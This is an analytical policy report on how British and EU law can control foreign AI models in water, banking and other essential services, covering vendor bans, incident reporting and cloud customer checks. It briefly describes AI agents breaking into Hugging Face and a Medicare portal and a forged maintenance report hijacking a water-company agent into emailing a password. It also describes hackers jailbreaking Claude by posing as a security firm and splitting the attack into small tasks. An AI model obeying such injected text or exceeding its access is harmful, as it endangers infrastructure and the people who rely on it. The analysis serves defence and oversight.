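In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make the testing agreements binding and put AISI at arm's length from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the government as drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of the most advanced models, but the government has never introduced one.

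The companies had already agreed in principle to what that bill would have required, so complying might have demanded little extra from them at first. The bill would have been harder to apply to a Chinese developer that never joined the agreement, because making a voluntary commitment legally binding mainly affects companies that made the commitment and have something to lose in Britain.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

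The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to the question in November 2026 and found ten gaps in Britain's framework. It wants new laws aimed at known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The gaps differ greatly in how much they depend on a foreign company's cooperation:

| Gap the committee identified | What closing it would take if the company is American or Chinese |
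|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Parliament can decide this without the company |
| No legal power to obtain models | The company must hand over the model, and its home state must allow it |
| No independent check on safety claims | Testers can check some claims about open weights alone; a closed model needs the company's help |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Inspectors would need access to laboratories that are mostly abroad |
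| No safety evidence required before release | A company with British customers has a reason to provide it; one that posts weights online has little |
| No compulsory incident reporting | The company must own up, though the law could also make British victims report |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The company must obey, or British firms must stop supplying it |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | The company must wait before publishing weights, because no order can recall them |
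| Weak liability and compensation | A British court can reach assets in Britain; elsewhere it depends on foreign courts |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Britain can protect someone who works in London, but hardly someone in Hangzhou |

The second gap, access, affects AISI most directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have staff in London and many British customers, so a large fine or the loss of the British market would matter to them. They would probably comply with a reasonable testing law as long as the US government did not object. Moonshot has much less at stake in Britain. It could publish its next model from Beijing, and British officials would have to wait to download it until everyone else could.

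Requiring developers to prove a model safe before release would give AISI more time to test American models, but might not delay a Chinese open-weight model with similar abilities. The requirement would still be worth having if American models are still released first and are still more capable, because British defenders can learn from early tests what downloadable models may be able to do some months later.

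Compulsory incident reporting may be easier to achieve, partly because a developer's home government might want it too. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. An American company already required to report to the US government could send a version to the UK government with little extra work, if the US government allowed it. Chinese companies would need some other reason to report incidents to the UK.

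### The human rights committee's regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had reached a related conclusion in September, starting from different concerns. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy, with examples such as facial recognition in public places and software that flags workers for discipline. It calls for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions.

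The committee objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often smaller and less able to spot a problem. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

This is a fair criticism of AI contracts, but the remedy is harder to apply to foreign models. If a Yorkshire water company uses an assistant that a Leeds firm built on Kimi, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, knows most about the model but would be the hardest of the three companies for a British regulator to punish. A law that moved responsibility entirely to Moonshot could leave nobody answerable in practice. Britain would still need duties on the Leeds firm and the water company, perhaps lighter ones if they had chosen a tested model.

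The report also considers requiring prior approval for high-risk activities. This can work without the foreign developer's consent because the organisation seeking approval is usually in Britain. If approval depended on test results, a developer that wanted British customers would have to provide its model for testing. AISI could test an open-weight model without the developer's involvement. But an attacker would not apply for approval, so the rule would protect organisations from choosing a bad model but do little to prevent hacking.

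If the UK created a regulator with legal powers, it would also have to decide whether AISI should take on that role or stay separate. If AISI imposed fines, companies might share less with its scientists. If it stayed separate, the regulator could require companies to hand over models for AISI to test, but companies would soon realise that a bad result might lead to a penalty.

### The government's answer so far

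Ministers have defended voluntary testing but have not committed to it permanently. In August, Narayan declined to rule out a law on testing before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a September letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

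In his statement of 12 October, Narayan announced an extension of a programme that uses advanced AI to find weaknesses in government software. The programme's pilots had dealt with 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. He said officials would plan how to respond when an AI agent causes serious harm, and ministers would consider additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He did not announce a legal right for AISI to test models.

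The statement relies on talks with the companies and the US government to secure access to models. These talks succeeded in October, when the US government changed its position, but could fail again if it reverses that change. The UK government can test Chinese open-weight models without an agreement once they are public, but the statement offers no way to access them before release.

In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the minister told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A company that ignored him would face no specific penalty. The government also promised in the press release to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say what would make a testing law necessary.

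In the statement, Narayan said the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify claims about how companies develop and run AI, which might eventually reduce the need for trust. If a chip could reliably record a training run, a company could prove how much computing it had used without handing over the model. A developer and its home state might accept that more readily than an inspection. But this is still research, and a foreign company would have to agree to use the hardware.

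The government had until mid-November to answer the human rights committee. Its reply to the business committee is due in January 2027, if it keeps to the same two-month timetable.

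## Controlling foreign AI in essential services and government

British ministers cannot make Moonshot AI repair a flaw in its model, but they can stop a Yorkshire water company from connecting that model to its pumps. They can enforce such a ban because the water company has premises, a licence and directors in Britain and cannot move its operations abroad to avoid a fine.

Governments already use this method for ordinary cybersecurity. The law lists essential services and requires the organisations running them to protect their computer systems, check their suppliers and report serious incidents. A regulator can inspect and fine these organisations. If that is not enough, the state can regulate an important supplier directly or order its customers to stop using it.

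The duties fall on the company using the model, so they apply whether the model is downloaded or hosted. They should make the company harder to break into, but they do not restrain attackers.

### Who the UK Bill covers

The 2018 network regulations apply to energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some online services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to large data centres and to companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances. A minister told the Lords, in a debate published by Westminster Brief, that the Bill would also add medium and large managed service providers, which have "deep access" to other organisations' systems because they run or monitor their IT.

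Organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72, according to Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms trade body. As introduced, the Bill set a maximum fine for the worst breaches of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Bill did not treat AI companies as a separate category. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its list of digital services, mainly to make ministers say whether the list already included large language models. Her amendment appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which also contains the government's amendments from August.

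The Leeds software firm that supplies the water company's assistant might count as a managed service provider if it connects to the company's systems to keep the assistant running, but probably not if it only sells the software and provides telephone support. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the Bill to explicitly exempt software firms without continuing administrative access to a customer's systems. This distinction is sensible for ordinary software, but an AI agent can have that kind of access itself, even if nobody at the firm that built it does.

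### How a supplier becomes "critical"

A small firm would normally fall outside the rules for managed service providers. Narayan, the AI minister, accepted that size was "not a complete or perfect proxy" for risk. He told MPs that smaller firms could be regulated if regulators designated them as critical suppliers (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

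Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a company that met all of these conditions:

- it supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the rules cover;
- it relies on computer networks to do so;
- an incident affecting those networks could disrupt the essential service;
- the disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

The UK government says the most important suppliers would have to meet security requirements once designated. Later regulations would set out what essential services must do about their suppliers, such as security checks, contract terms and plans for keeping the service running.

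An American company that sells a water company access to its model through an API could meet these conditions if the water company depended on the model heavily enough. Moonshot would be much harder to designate if the Leeds firm had downloaded its model, because Moonshot would have no contract with the water company and an attack on Moonshot's networks in Beijing would not affect the copy in Leeds. The regulator could designate the Leeds firm. That firm can filter the model's inputs or replace the model, but it cannot explain how Moonshot trained it.

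Lord Ravensdale wanted to stop regulators from designating a supplier solely because one essential service relied on it. This would spare many small firms the burden of designation, but it would also exclude a specialist whose AI agent ran the pumps of a single large water company, however many homes that company served.

### The power to ban a vendor

On 24 August 2026 the government proposed a more direct power. The text, tabled by Baroness Lloyd, the cybersecurity minister, would let a senior minister give an organisation a "vendor-related direction" about another company's goods or services. The senior minister would have to judge that using them could create a national security risk, that the direction was necessary and that its demands were proportionate.

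A direction could ban an organisation from buying a product, limit how it used one, or make it modify, disable or remove one already installed. The customer would have to obey whether the vendor was based in Britain or abroad, so ministers would need nothing from the vendor or its home state.

The power is modelled on the one ministers used to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks, but covers far more of the economy. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) lists the sectors covered as energy, water, transport, health, data centres and managed services. Ministers could extend the power by regulation to anyone who provides "essential goods or services", including companies the rest of the Bill does not cover.

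This power works better for open-weight models than critical-supplier designation does. Ministers could ban the water company from using the Leeds firm's assistant while it contained Kimi, without having to show that Moonshot supplied anyone in Britain.

But each direction would have to name the vendor and the product. A telecoms engineer can identify a Huawei mast by sight, but an order against "Kimi" would work only if someone could trace the origin of the model weights in a British product.

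The government also wants the power to set up a mandatory referral scheme, in which organisations submit certain purchases to ministers for a decision. Regulations could select purchases by value, by importance to the service or by vendor. This would work for a contract to install new pumps. But downloading an open-weight model costs nothing, and a software firm can swap models during an existing contract, so neither would count as a purchase unless the regulations defined it as one.

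Secrecy is the most contentious part. Ministers would normally have to consult the customer and the vendor, but could skip this on national security grounds. They could also forbid the customer to reveal that the direction exists. Martin reports that the government would publish a notice naming the organisation that received a direction, though it could withhold details and would not have to identify the vendor. Under the Huawei law, ministers must publicly designate the vendor before issuing a direction.

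Some secrecy is justified because a public notice might reveal how British intelligence found a backdoor, or show an attacker which water company still has the product installed. But secrecy also creates a security risk. If ministers quietly order one water company to remove a compromised model, a hospital using the same model gets no warning. Ministers would have to find the other users and direct them too, or let the NCSC warn everyone.

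### The October AI clause

The August power deals with the customer, but on 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. It adds that consultation with industry and secondary legislation will follow.

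Narayan had announced the change a week earlier. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that he wanted the Bill to cover reporting serious incidents and near misses, reviewing serious incidents, and reducing AI risk in essential services.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article on the website UnHerd, describes a much wider power, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The two descriptions are compatible, since Telecompaper gives the purpose of the clause and Smith describes the means of achieving it. Investigating an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would require the developer's logs and access to its model.

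Smith also argues that the Bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model, or a product built on its open-weight model. This is plausible if the developer sells access through an API, but covering a developer that has only published its weights would require a looser test than the one in the original Bill.

Much depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, told Muncaster that the success of incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, which models counted as "frontier" and what counted as an incident. She added that companies also need to monitor their agents as they run. A 24-hour reporting deadline is little use if nobody notices the incident, as when an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal and it took months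 for anyone to detect and disclose it.

Enforcement abroad would be uneven, because a British fine would matter far more to Google than to Moonshot. The August power is more effective than a fine against a company like Moonshot. If ministers could show a risk to national security, they could tell essential services to stop using the company's models until it cooperated. That threat only matters to a developer that earns money from British customers.

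Peers had suggested going further. Clement-Jones proposed letting AISI set safety standards for the most advanced models, inspect them and order companies to suspend any that threatened essential services. He, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding also proposed a "last-resort" power to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. The plan included regular drills and the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order.

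A shutdown order could stop a copy of Kimi hosted in a British data centre. If the model were hosted in Virginia, the order could not shut it down but might force the provider to cut off British users. Either way, a hospital that relied on the model would lose access along with everyone else, which would be dangerous.

### Whether Parliament has scrutinised these powers

The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and reached committee stage in the Lords on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Smith expected peers to debate the AI clause on 26 October, at the last stage for substantial amendments. The Commons must agree to anything the Lords add before the Bill can become law. Even then, the power to ban vendors cannot be used until ministers specify in regulations which organisations can receive directions.

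These dates support the complaint about scrutiny. MPs finished their detailed examination of the Bill before either power was in it. Peers had eight days between when the vendor power was published and when their committee stage began, and seven between when the AI clause was tabled and when it was expected to be debated. The Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers, which check whether a bill gives ministers too much discretion, reported on the Bill in July, before ministers had proposed either change.

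Smith slightly overstates when she calls that Monday the only real chance for scrutiny in both Houses, because MPs debate Lords amendments separately. But those debates are usually short, and MPs cannot call witnesses as a committee can.

The government's main argument for the vendor powers is speed: Lloyd said they would let ministers "act before a threat materialises". Leaving details to regulations also makes some sense for AI, since a definition of an advanced model written in early 2025 would already look dated. But this does not explain the secrecy, or why ministers, who had been promising AI legislation since 2024, waited until the Bill's final stages to add a power over AI companies.

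The text contains some safeguards. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations specifying who can receive a vendor direction, except in urgent cases. The government would also report each year on how many directions it had given and to which sectors, but Parliament might still have no way of judging whether ministers had used the power well.

MPs had already run into this difficulty with the Bill's original power to direct organisations on national security grounds. In February, Ben Spencer, a Conservative, asked whether some part of Parliament could examine directions that ministers had redacted, and the minister said "Yes". Two weeks later, after receiving a letter on the subject, Spencer returned to the answer on a point of order (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). A small committee of MPs and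 peers with security clearance, like the one that oversees the intelligence agencies, could read the full directions without publishing them.

The criticism that these powers lack scrutiny is stronger than the criticism that they are too broad. A narrow list of banned products would be out of date within months, and ministers can use the vendor power only if they consider each direction necessary and proportionate. The AI clause is harder to defend on this ground while so much of its effect depends on regulations that have not been written yet.

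The government has been less willing to plan publicly for dependence on foreign technology as a whole. In June, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy for this dependence, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Another proposal, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), was for a review of regulated organisations that foreign states own or control. The review would have covered a water company with a Chinese state investor, but not a British-owned water company that runs a Chinese AI model.

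### The EU's rules for essential services and banks

The EU's network security directive, NIS2, covers more of the economy than the British Bill. It applies mainly to medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including food, waste, chemicals, vehicle manufacturing and public administration as well as energy, health and water. Member states had until October 2024 to put it into national law, and many were late.

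NIS2 requires organisations to manage the risks from their direct suppliers, taking into account each supplier's weaknesses and the quality of its security. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for failures. National authorities can inspect the most important organisations, give them binding instructions and fine them up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

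The directive does not mention general-purpose models, but it still covers their use. If a hospital connects a chatbot to patients' records, the chatbot becomes part of the systems that the hospital must protect. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) points out that several laws can apply to one agent at once, depending on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. The word "direct" is the weak point, because the Lyon firm is the water company's direct supplier, but the developer of its model may be two or three steps further back.

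Banks follow stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. For important functions, those contracts must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for ending the contract without disrupting its business.

DORA's exit plans address the risk of losing access to a service more directly than any other rule in this field. A bank that used an American model to check payments for fraud would have needed another way to check them on the day the US government barred foreigners from using the model. An exit plan would not be enough if every alternative came from the same country or performed much worse.

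DORA also lets EU supervisors oversee technology companies on which many financial firms depend. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A company on the list that is based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year if banks are to keep using it. Supervisors can inspect its premises outside the EU only if the company consents and the local authorities do not object.

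A bank that downloads an open-weight model may have no supplier of the model to enter in its register. It would have to list the cloud company that hosts the model, but not the developer. In Britain, banks also fall outside the Bill. Financial regulators supervise banks' technology separately, and the Treasury can designate critical suppliers to the financial sector.

### The EU's proposed rules on high-risk suppliers

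In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to add a power closer to Britain's vendor directions. After a risk assessment, the Commission could identify a country as a cybersecurity concern and list companies based in or controlled from that country as high-risk suppliers. Organisations in the sectors that NIS2 covers might then have to keep those suppliers' components out of their most important systems. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal.

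The Commission designed these rules with telecoms equipment in mind, and mobile operators would have three years to remove listed suppliers' components. The effect on AI would depend on whether the Commission treated a model as a component and which systems it considered important. The Commission could reasonably bar a Chinese model from pump controls but allow its use for summarising letters.

The British and European approaches would have different weaknesses. Britain could act against one product within days, but the product's other users might never hear about the action. An EU list would be public and apply in every member state, so a supplier could not avoid it by selling in another EU country. But the list would take longer to agree, and the EU would judge suppliers largely by their country, so it might ban a secure Chinese model running on French servers while allowing an easily hijacked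 American one.

### Official devices and public contracts

Governments have acted fastest to restrict their own staff's use of foreign AI. They can change the rules for official phones without a new law, and several did so within weeks of DeepSeek becoming famous in January 2025.

| Government | Who had to comply | What the rule covered |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, early 2025 | Government bodies, state schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure | Use of DeepSeek's services |
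| Australia, February 2025 | Federal departments and agencies, but not bodies such as the national broadcaster | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on government systems and devices |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | The state administration; operators of critical systems had to respond to an official warning | DeepSeek's apps, websites and API, but not open models run locally without contact with its servers |

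The Czech rule fits the risk best because it was mainly a response to data reaching a company subject to Chinese law. It does not deal with flaws in the model itself.

Australia's rule is simpler to enforce because an IT department can block an app and a web address. Blocking them does not detect a DeepSeek model inside another company's product or stop an official from pasting a document into the app on a personal phone. Britain banned TikTok from government devices in 2023 but did not announce a similar ban on DeepSeek when these governments acted.

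Public bodies have more control through contracts than through device bans. Under the Procurement Act 2023, British authorities can exclude a supplier on national security grounds, and ministers can put a company on a list that bars it from certain contracts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU have no right to equal treatment in public tenders. China has no such agreement, while the United States does.

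These rules apply to the company that bids. If the Leeds firm offers a council an assistant built on Kimi, the bidder is British and Moonshot is not a subcontractor. A council that cares about the model has to use the contract to make the supplier disclose which model the product uses and where it runs, and get permission before changing the model. This costs little and does not require new legislation.

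### One water company under both systems

Suppose the Leeds firm turns its assistant into an agent that reads maintenance reports, orders parts and proposes new pump settings. The agent uses a downloaded copy of Kimi on a server in Britain. The Lyon firm sells the same product to a French water company.

Each company has to decide what the agent may access and control before switching it on. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports the British agency's advice to restrict access, keep people in charge, log what the agent does and be able to "pull the plug" quickly. The water company could let the agent read reports and draft orders but require an engineer to approve every change to a pump. It should also store the pump passwords where the agent cannot read them and keep enough trained staff to run the network by hand.

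In France, the AI Act also covers the agent, even if an engineer must approve every action, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Ordering parts would not normally make the agent high-risk, but it would be high-risk if its maker intended it to serve as a safety component in the water supply, for example by controlling pressure. The Lyon firm would then have to manage the agent's risks and build in logging and human oversight, and the water company would have to assign competent people to supervise it. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2027.

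Now a forged maintenance report persuades the agent to email a stranger the password for a pump station. The two companies' positions compare as follows:

| | Water company in Yorkshire | Water company in France |
|---|---|---|
| Is it covered? | Yes, if it supplies at least 200,000 people | Yes, if it is medium-sized or larger |
| When must it report a serious incident? | Within 24 hours, then in full within 72, under the Bill | Within 24 hours, then 72, with a final report within a month |
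| Who can act against the software firm? | The cyber regulators, if it is a managed service provider or a critical supplier | The AI Act authorities, because it is the system's provider; NIS2 authorities too, if it manages the company's IT |
| Who can question Moonshot? | The government, if regulations under the AI clause extend that far | The AI Office |
| Who can order the model's removal? | A senior minister, for national security reasons | National authorities now; the proposed supplier rules could also require it |

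Britain's Bill would treat an event as an incident if it was "capable of having" a harmful effect. A password exposed in an email would therefore count even if an engineer changed it before anyone used it. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed narrowing the phrase to "likely to have". This would spare companies from reporting many harmless faults, but the regulator would also lose reports of some near misses, which it needs to learn that agents built on a certain model are easy to hijack.

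The regulator could not tell from either system whether the fault was in the model, the Leeds firm's instructions or the water company's choice of permissions. Testers could examine the weights and run the forged report through the agent again. If the model were closed and its provider had since updated it, testers would need the provider's help to repeat the attack on the old version.

Both regulators could still prevent most of the harm without identifying its cause. If the agent had been unable to read the password, the forged report would have had no effect, whichever country the model came from.

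### Who remains uncovered

Food companies, supermarkets and carmakers are the largest group not covered by Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers want the Bill to focus on immediate threats to daily life, such as "keeping the lights on, the taps running and the NHS going", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*. They instead wrote to large companies, urging them to improve their defences. Yet a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks in 2025 and damaged many of its suppliers. The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium and large companies in food and car manufacturing.

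Central government departments and local councils also fall outside the Bill's main duties. Ministers say they will hold departments to similar standards through internal policy, but no regulator will fine a department that falls short. NIS2 covers central government, except in areas such as defence, and lets member states decide whether to include local authorities.

Small organisations are mostly exempt in both the UK and EU systems, even though an attacker can use a small supplier to reach a large customer. An amendment published by the UK Parliament would require the government to consider risks that begin outside the regulated organisations when it periodically reviews the law. This could help the government understand the risk from exempt suppliers, but it would not give those suppliers any new duties.

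Universities, charities and most private firms can connect a foreign AI agent to their email without telling any cyber regulator, as long as they follow data protection law. A regulated company can also lose control of its information without buying anything. If an engineer at the Yorkshire water company pastes a maintenance report into a free chatbot, there is no contract for a regulator to inspect or purchase for a minister to block.

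## Using cloud companies to check customers and models

Many private firms not covered by the rules for essential services run AI on rented computers, and so do some attackers. The cloud companies that supply these computers are easy to find. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. The EU relies on American companies too. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports that EU-based companies' share of the European cloud market has fallen from about 29% in 2017.

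Amazon and Microsoft are subject to American law, but they also have staff, data centres and large revenues in Britain and the EU, so regulators there can inspect and fine them. Regulators can hardly do that to Moonshot AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares companies that rent out computing power with banks, which check who their customers are and what they do. A government could ask cloud companies to identify customers, watch for dangerous use, or refuse to host models that lack certain documents or tests.

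### Identifying customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, has proposed the most detailed plan for customer checks. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers.

A cloud company would collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would collect the same details about anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. It would then check documents or other records until it had a "reasonable belief" about who these people were. If the check failed, the company could monitor the account more closely or refuse to open it. It would also need a way to help legitimate customers who failed the check by mistake. Foreign firms that resold American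 cloud services would have to run the same checks.

Identity checks might pass a criminal with a stolen passport and fail an honest start-up in a country with poor company records. Five partners who each owned 20% of a company would all fall below the ownership limit, so the cloud company would have to work out which of them was in control. Some businesses that the agency consulted thought hackers were skilled enough to avoid the checks altogether.

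The checks also cover only the direct customer. If the Lyon firm rented the servers for its maintenance assistant, the cloud company would learn a lot about the firm but nothing about the water company using the assistant.

The American plan would probably also have missed people who only sent prompts to a model that the cloud company was already running, because it covered machines on which customers could run software of their own choice. Cloud companies would have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but not an attacker who rented a server to run a downloaded copy of Kimi, since that involves no training.

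### What became of the American plan

President Trump ordered the customer checks in January 2021, and President Biden added the reports on AI training in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the plan as unfinished in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was due to renew his call on 8 December 2026 for the US government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

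Business groups had opposed the plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked that cloud companies be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about the models they were training. This would cost little, but customers with something to hide could lie.

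American politicians have since concentrated on a different problem, which is that Chinese companies can rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The US government had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Congress has considered two bills on this:

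- The Remote Access Security Act would let the government apply export controls to remote use of chips. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's briefing, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.
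- The Cloud Security Act, which two congressmen introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, but would not make them do so (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*).

The Commerce Department then acted under its existing powers. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies worldwide. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

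The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, they would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

The operator of a Frankfurt data centre with American chips therefore has to find out who ultimately owns its largest customers, even though no European authority has asked it to. But the rule is meant to slow down Chinese AI developers and does little about hackers, who could run a trillion-parameter model on 16 H100s, about 2% of the limit.

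### Watching for dangerous use

How much a cloud company can see depends on what the customer rents. If the company runs the model itself, it can scan prompts and answers for signs of an attack, block the account and keep a record for investigators. If the customer rents an empty server and installs a model on it, the company normally sees only payments, processor use and network traffic.

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that cloud companies can probably use data they already collect to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Training keeps many processors busy together for weeks, while the load on a finished model rises and falls with users' requests. Companies can't tell from these patterns what users are asking the model to do. Network traffic may be more helpful here, because the attack programs that the NCSC described in November probe so many systems that they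 are easy to notice.

False alarms are a serious problem because attackers are rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 100 are attackers. Its detector catches 90% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. If the company closed every flagged account, more than 99% of the closures would be mistakes, so people would have to review each case.

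Many of the innocent customers would be security researchers, whose requests look much like an attacker's, and attackers take advantage of this. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The hackers had told the model they worked for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts. If the group had used an open-weight model on a rented server, no model provider would have been watching, and the cloud company would have had to spot the attack from its traffic.

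### Deciding which models to host

Cloud companies already choose which models to offer. Microsoft added DeepSeek-R1 to its catalogue in January 2025 and said it had tested the model for safety. In May, Smith told a Senate hearing that Microsoft did not let its staff use DeepSeek's app, partly because the app sent data to China. He also said that Microsoft had changed its hosted copy of the model to remove harmful side effects, but did not explain how.

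A government could set rules for this sort of decision instead of leaving it to private companies. Before offering a model, the host would need the developer's documentation, test results from a body such as AISI, and a digital fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the file. The host could use the fingerprint to prove that it was running the tested version. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a list of approved models would be much harder to evade than a list of banned ones.

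This would work reasonably well for a cloud company's own catalogue. Applying it to the files that customers put on rented servers would be much more intrusive, because the company would have to search those files for model weights.

Some unsafe models would also pass, because tests can miss a backdoor and documents can be false. Some small developers could not afford the tests, so their models would fail even if they were safe. In the EU, a host that demanded technical documentation for R1 might also be asking for more than the AI Act requires, because of the open-source exemption.

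### What UK and EU law asks of hosts

UK and EU law mostly requires cloud companies to protect their own systems and their customers' data.

| Law | What a cloud or data-centre company must do |
|---|---|
| UK network regulations, 2018 | Register with the data protection regulator, secure its cloud service and report serious incidents |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Do much the same for large data centres |
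| UK and EU data protection law | Handle customers' personal data on their instructions and keep it secure |
| EU NIS2 directive | Meet detailed security standards and report serious incidents |
| EU Digital Services Act | Act on reports of illegal content and tell the police about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety |
| EU Data Act | Help customers move to another cloud company, and protect non-personal data from foreign governments' demands that conflict with EU law |

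None of these laws requires cloud companies to verify who their customers are or test the models those customers run. NIS2 requires companies that register internet domain names to check who is buying them. Someone setting up a fake bank website therefore faces an identity check, but someone renting a server to attack the bank does not. The Digital Services Act also forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what customers store, so any European scheme for detecting misuse would have to be targeted unless the EU changed that law.

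Sanctions are a partial exception. In October 2025 the EU banned companies from supplying AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government. A cloud company must have some idea who its customers are to comply, but the ban doesn't set a standard procedure for finding out.

The Data Act covers data that data protection law leaves out, such as the water company's reports on weak pumps if they name nobody. It requires the cloud company to take reasonable steps to protect such data from unlawful foreign demands. The conflict remains when an American company receives a valid order from an American court.

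### The EU's planned cloud law

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published in June 2026, is mainly about dependence on foreign companies. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) says the proposal would also give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control.

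A French ministry could use these criteria to compare an American company's data centre in Paris with a French company's. The American one might do worse because of the CLOUD Act. Choosing the French one would help protect the ministry's data and supply, but would not make hacking harder, because an attacker can rent a French server as easily as an American one.

Under these criteria, officials who judged only the cloud service might also rate a Chinese open-weight model on French-owned servers as safer than a closed American model on American ones. That may be right for confidentiality, but the ministry would still have to test whether forged emails could hijack the Chinese model.

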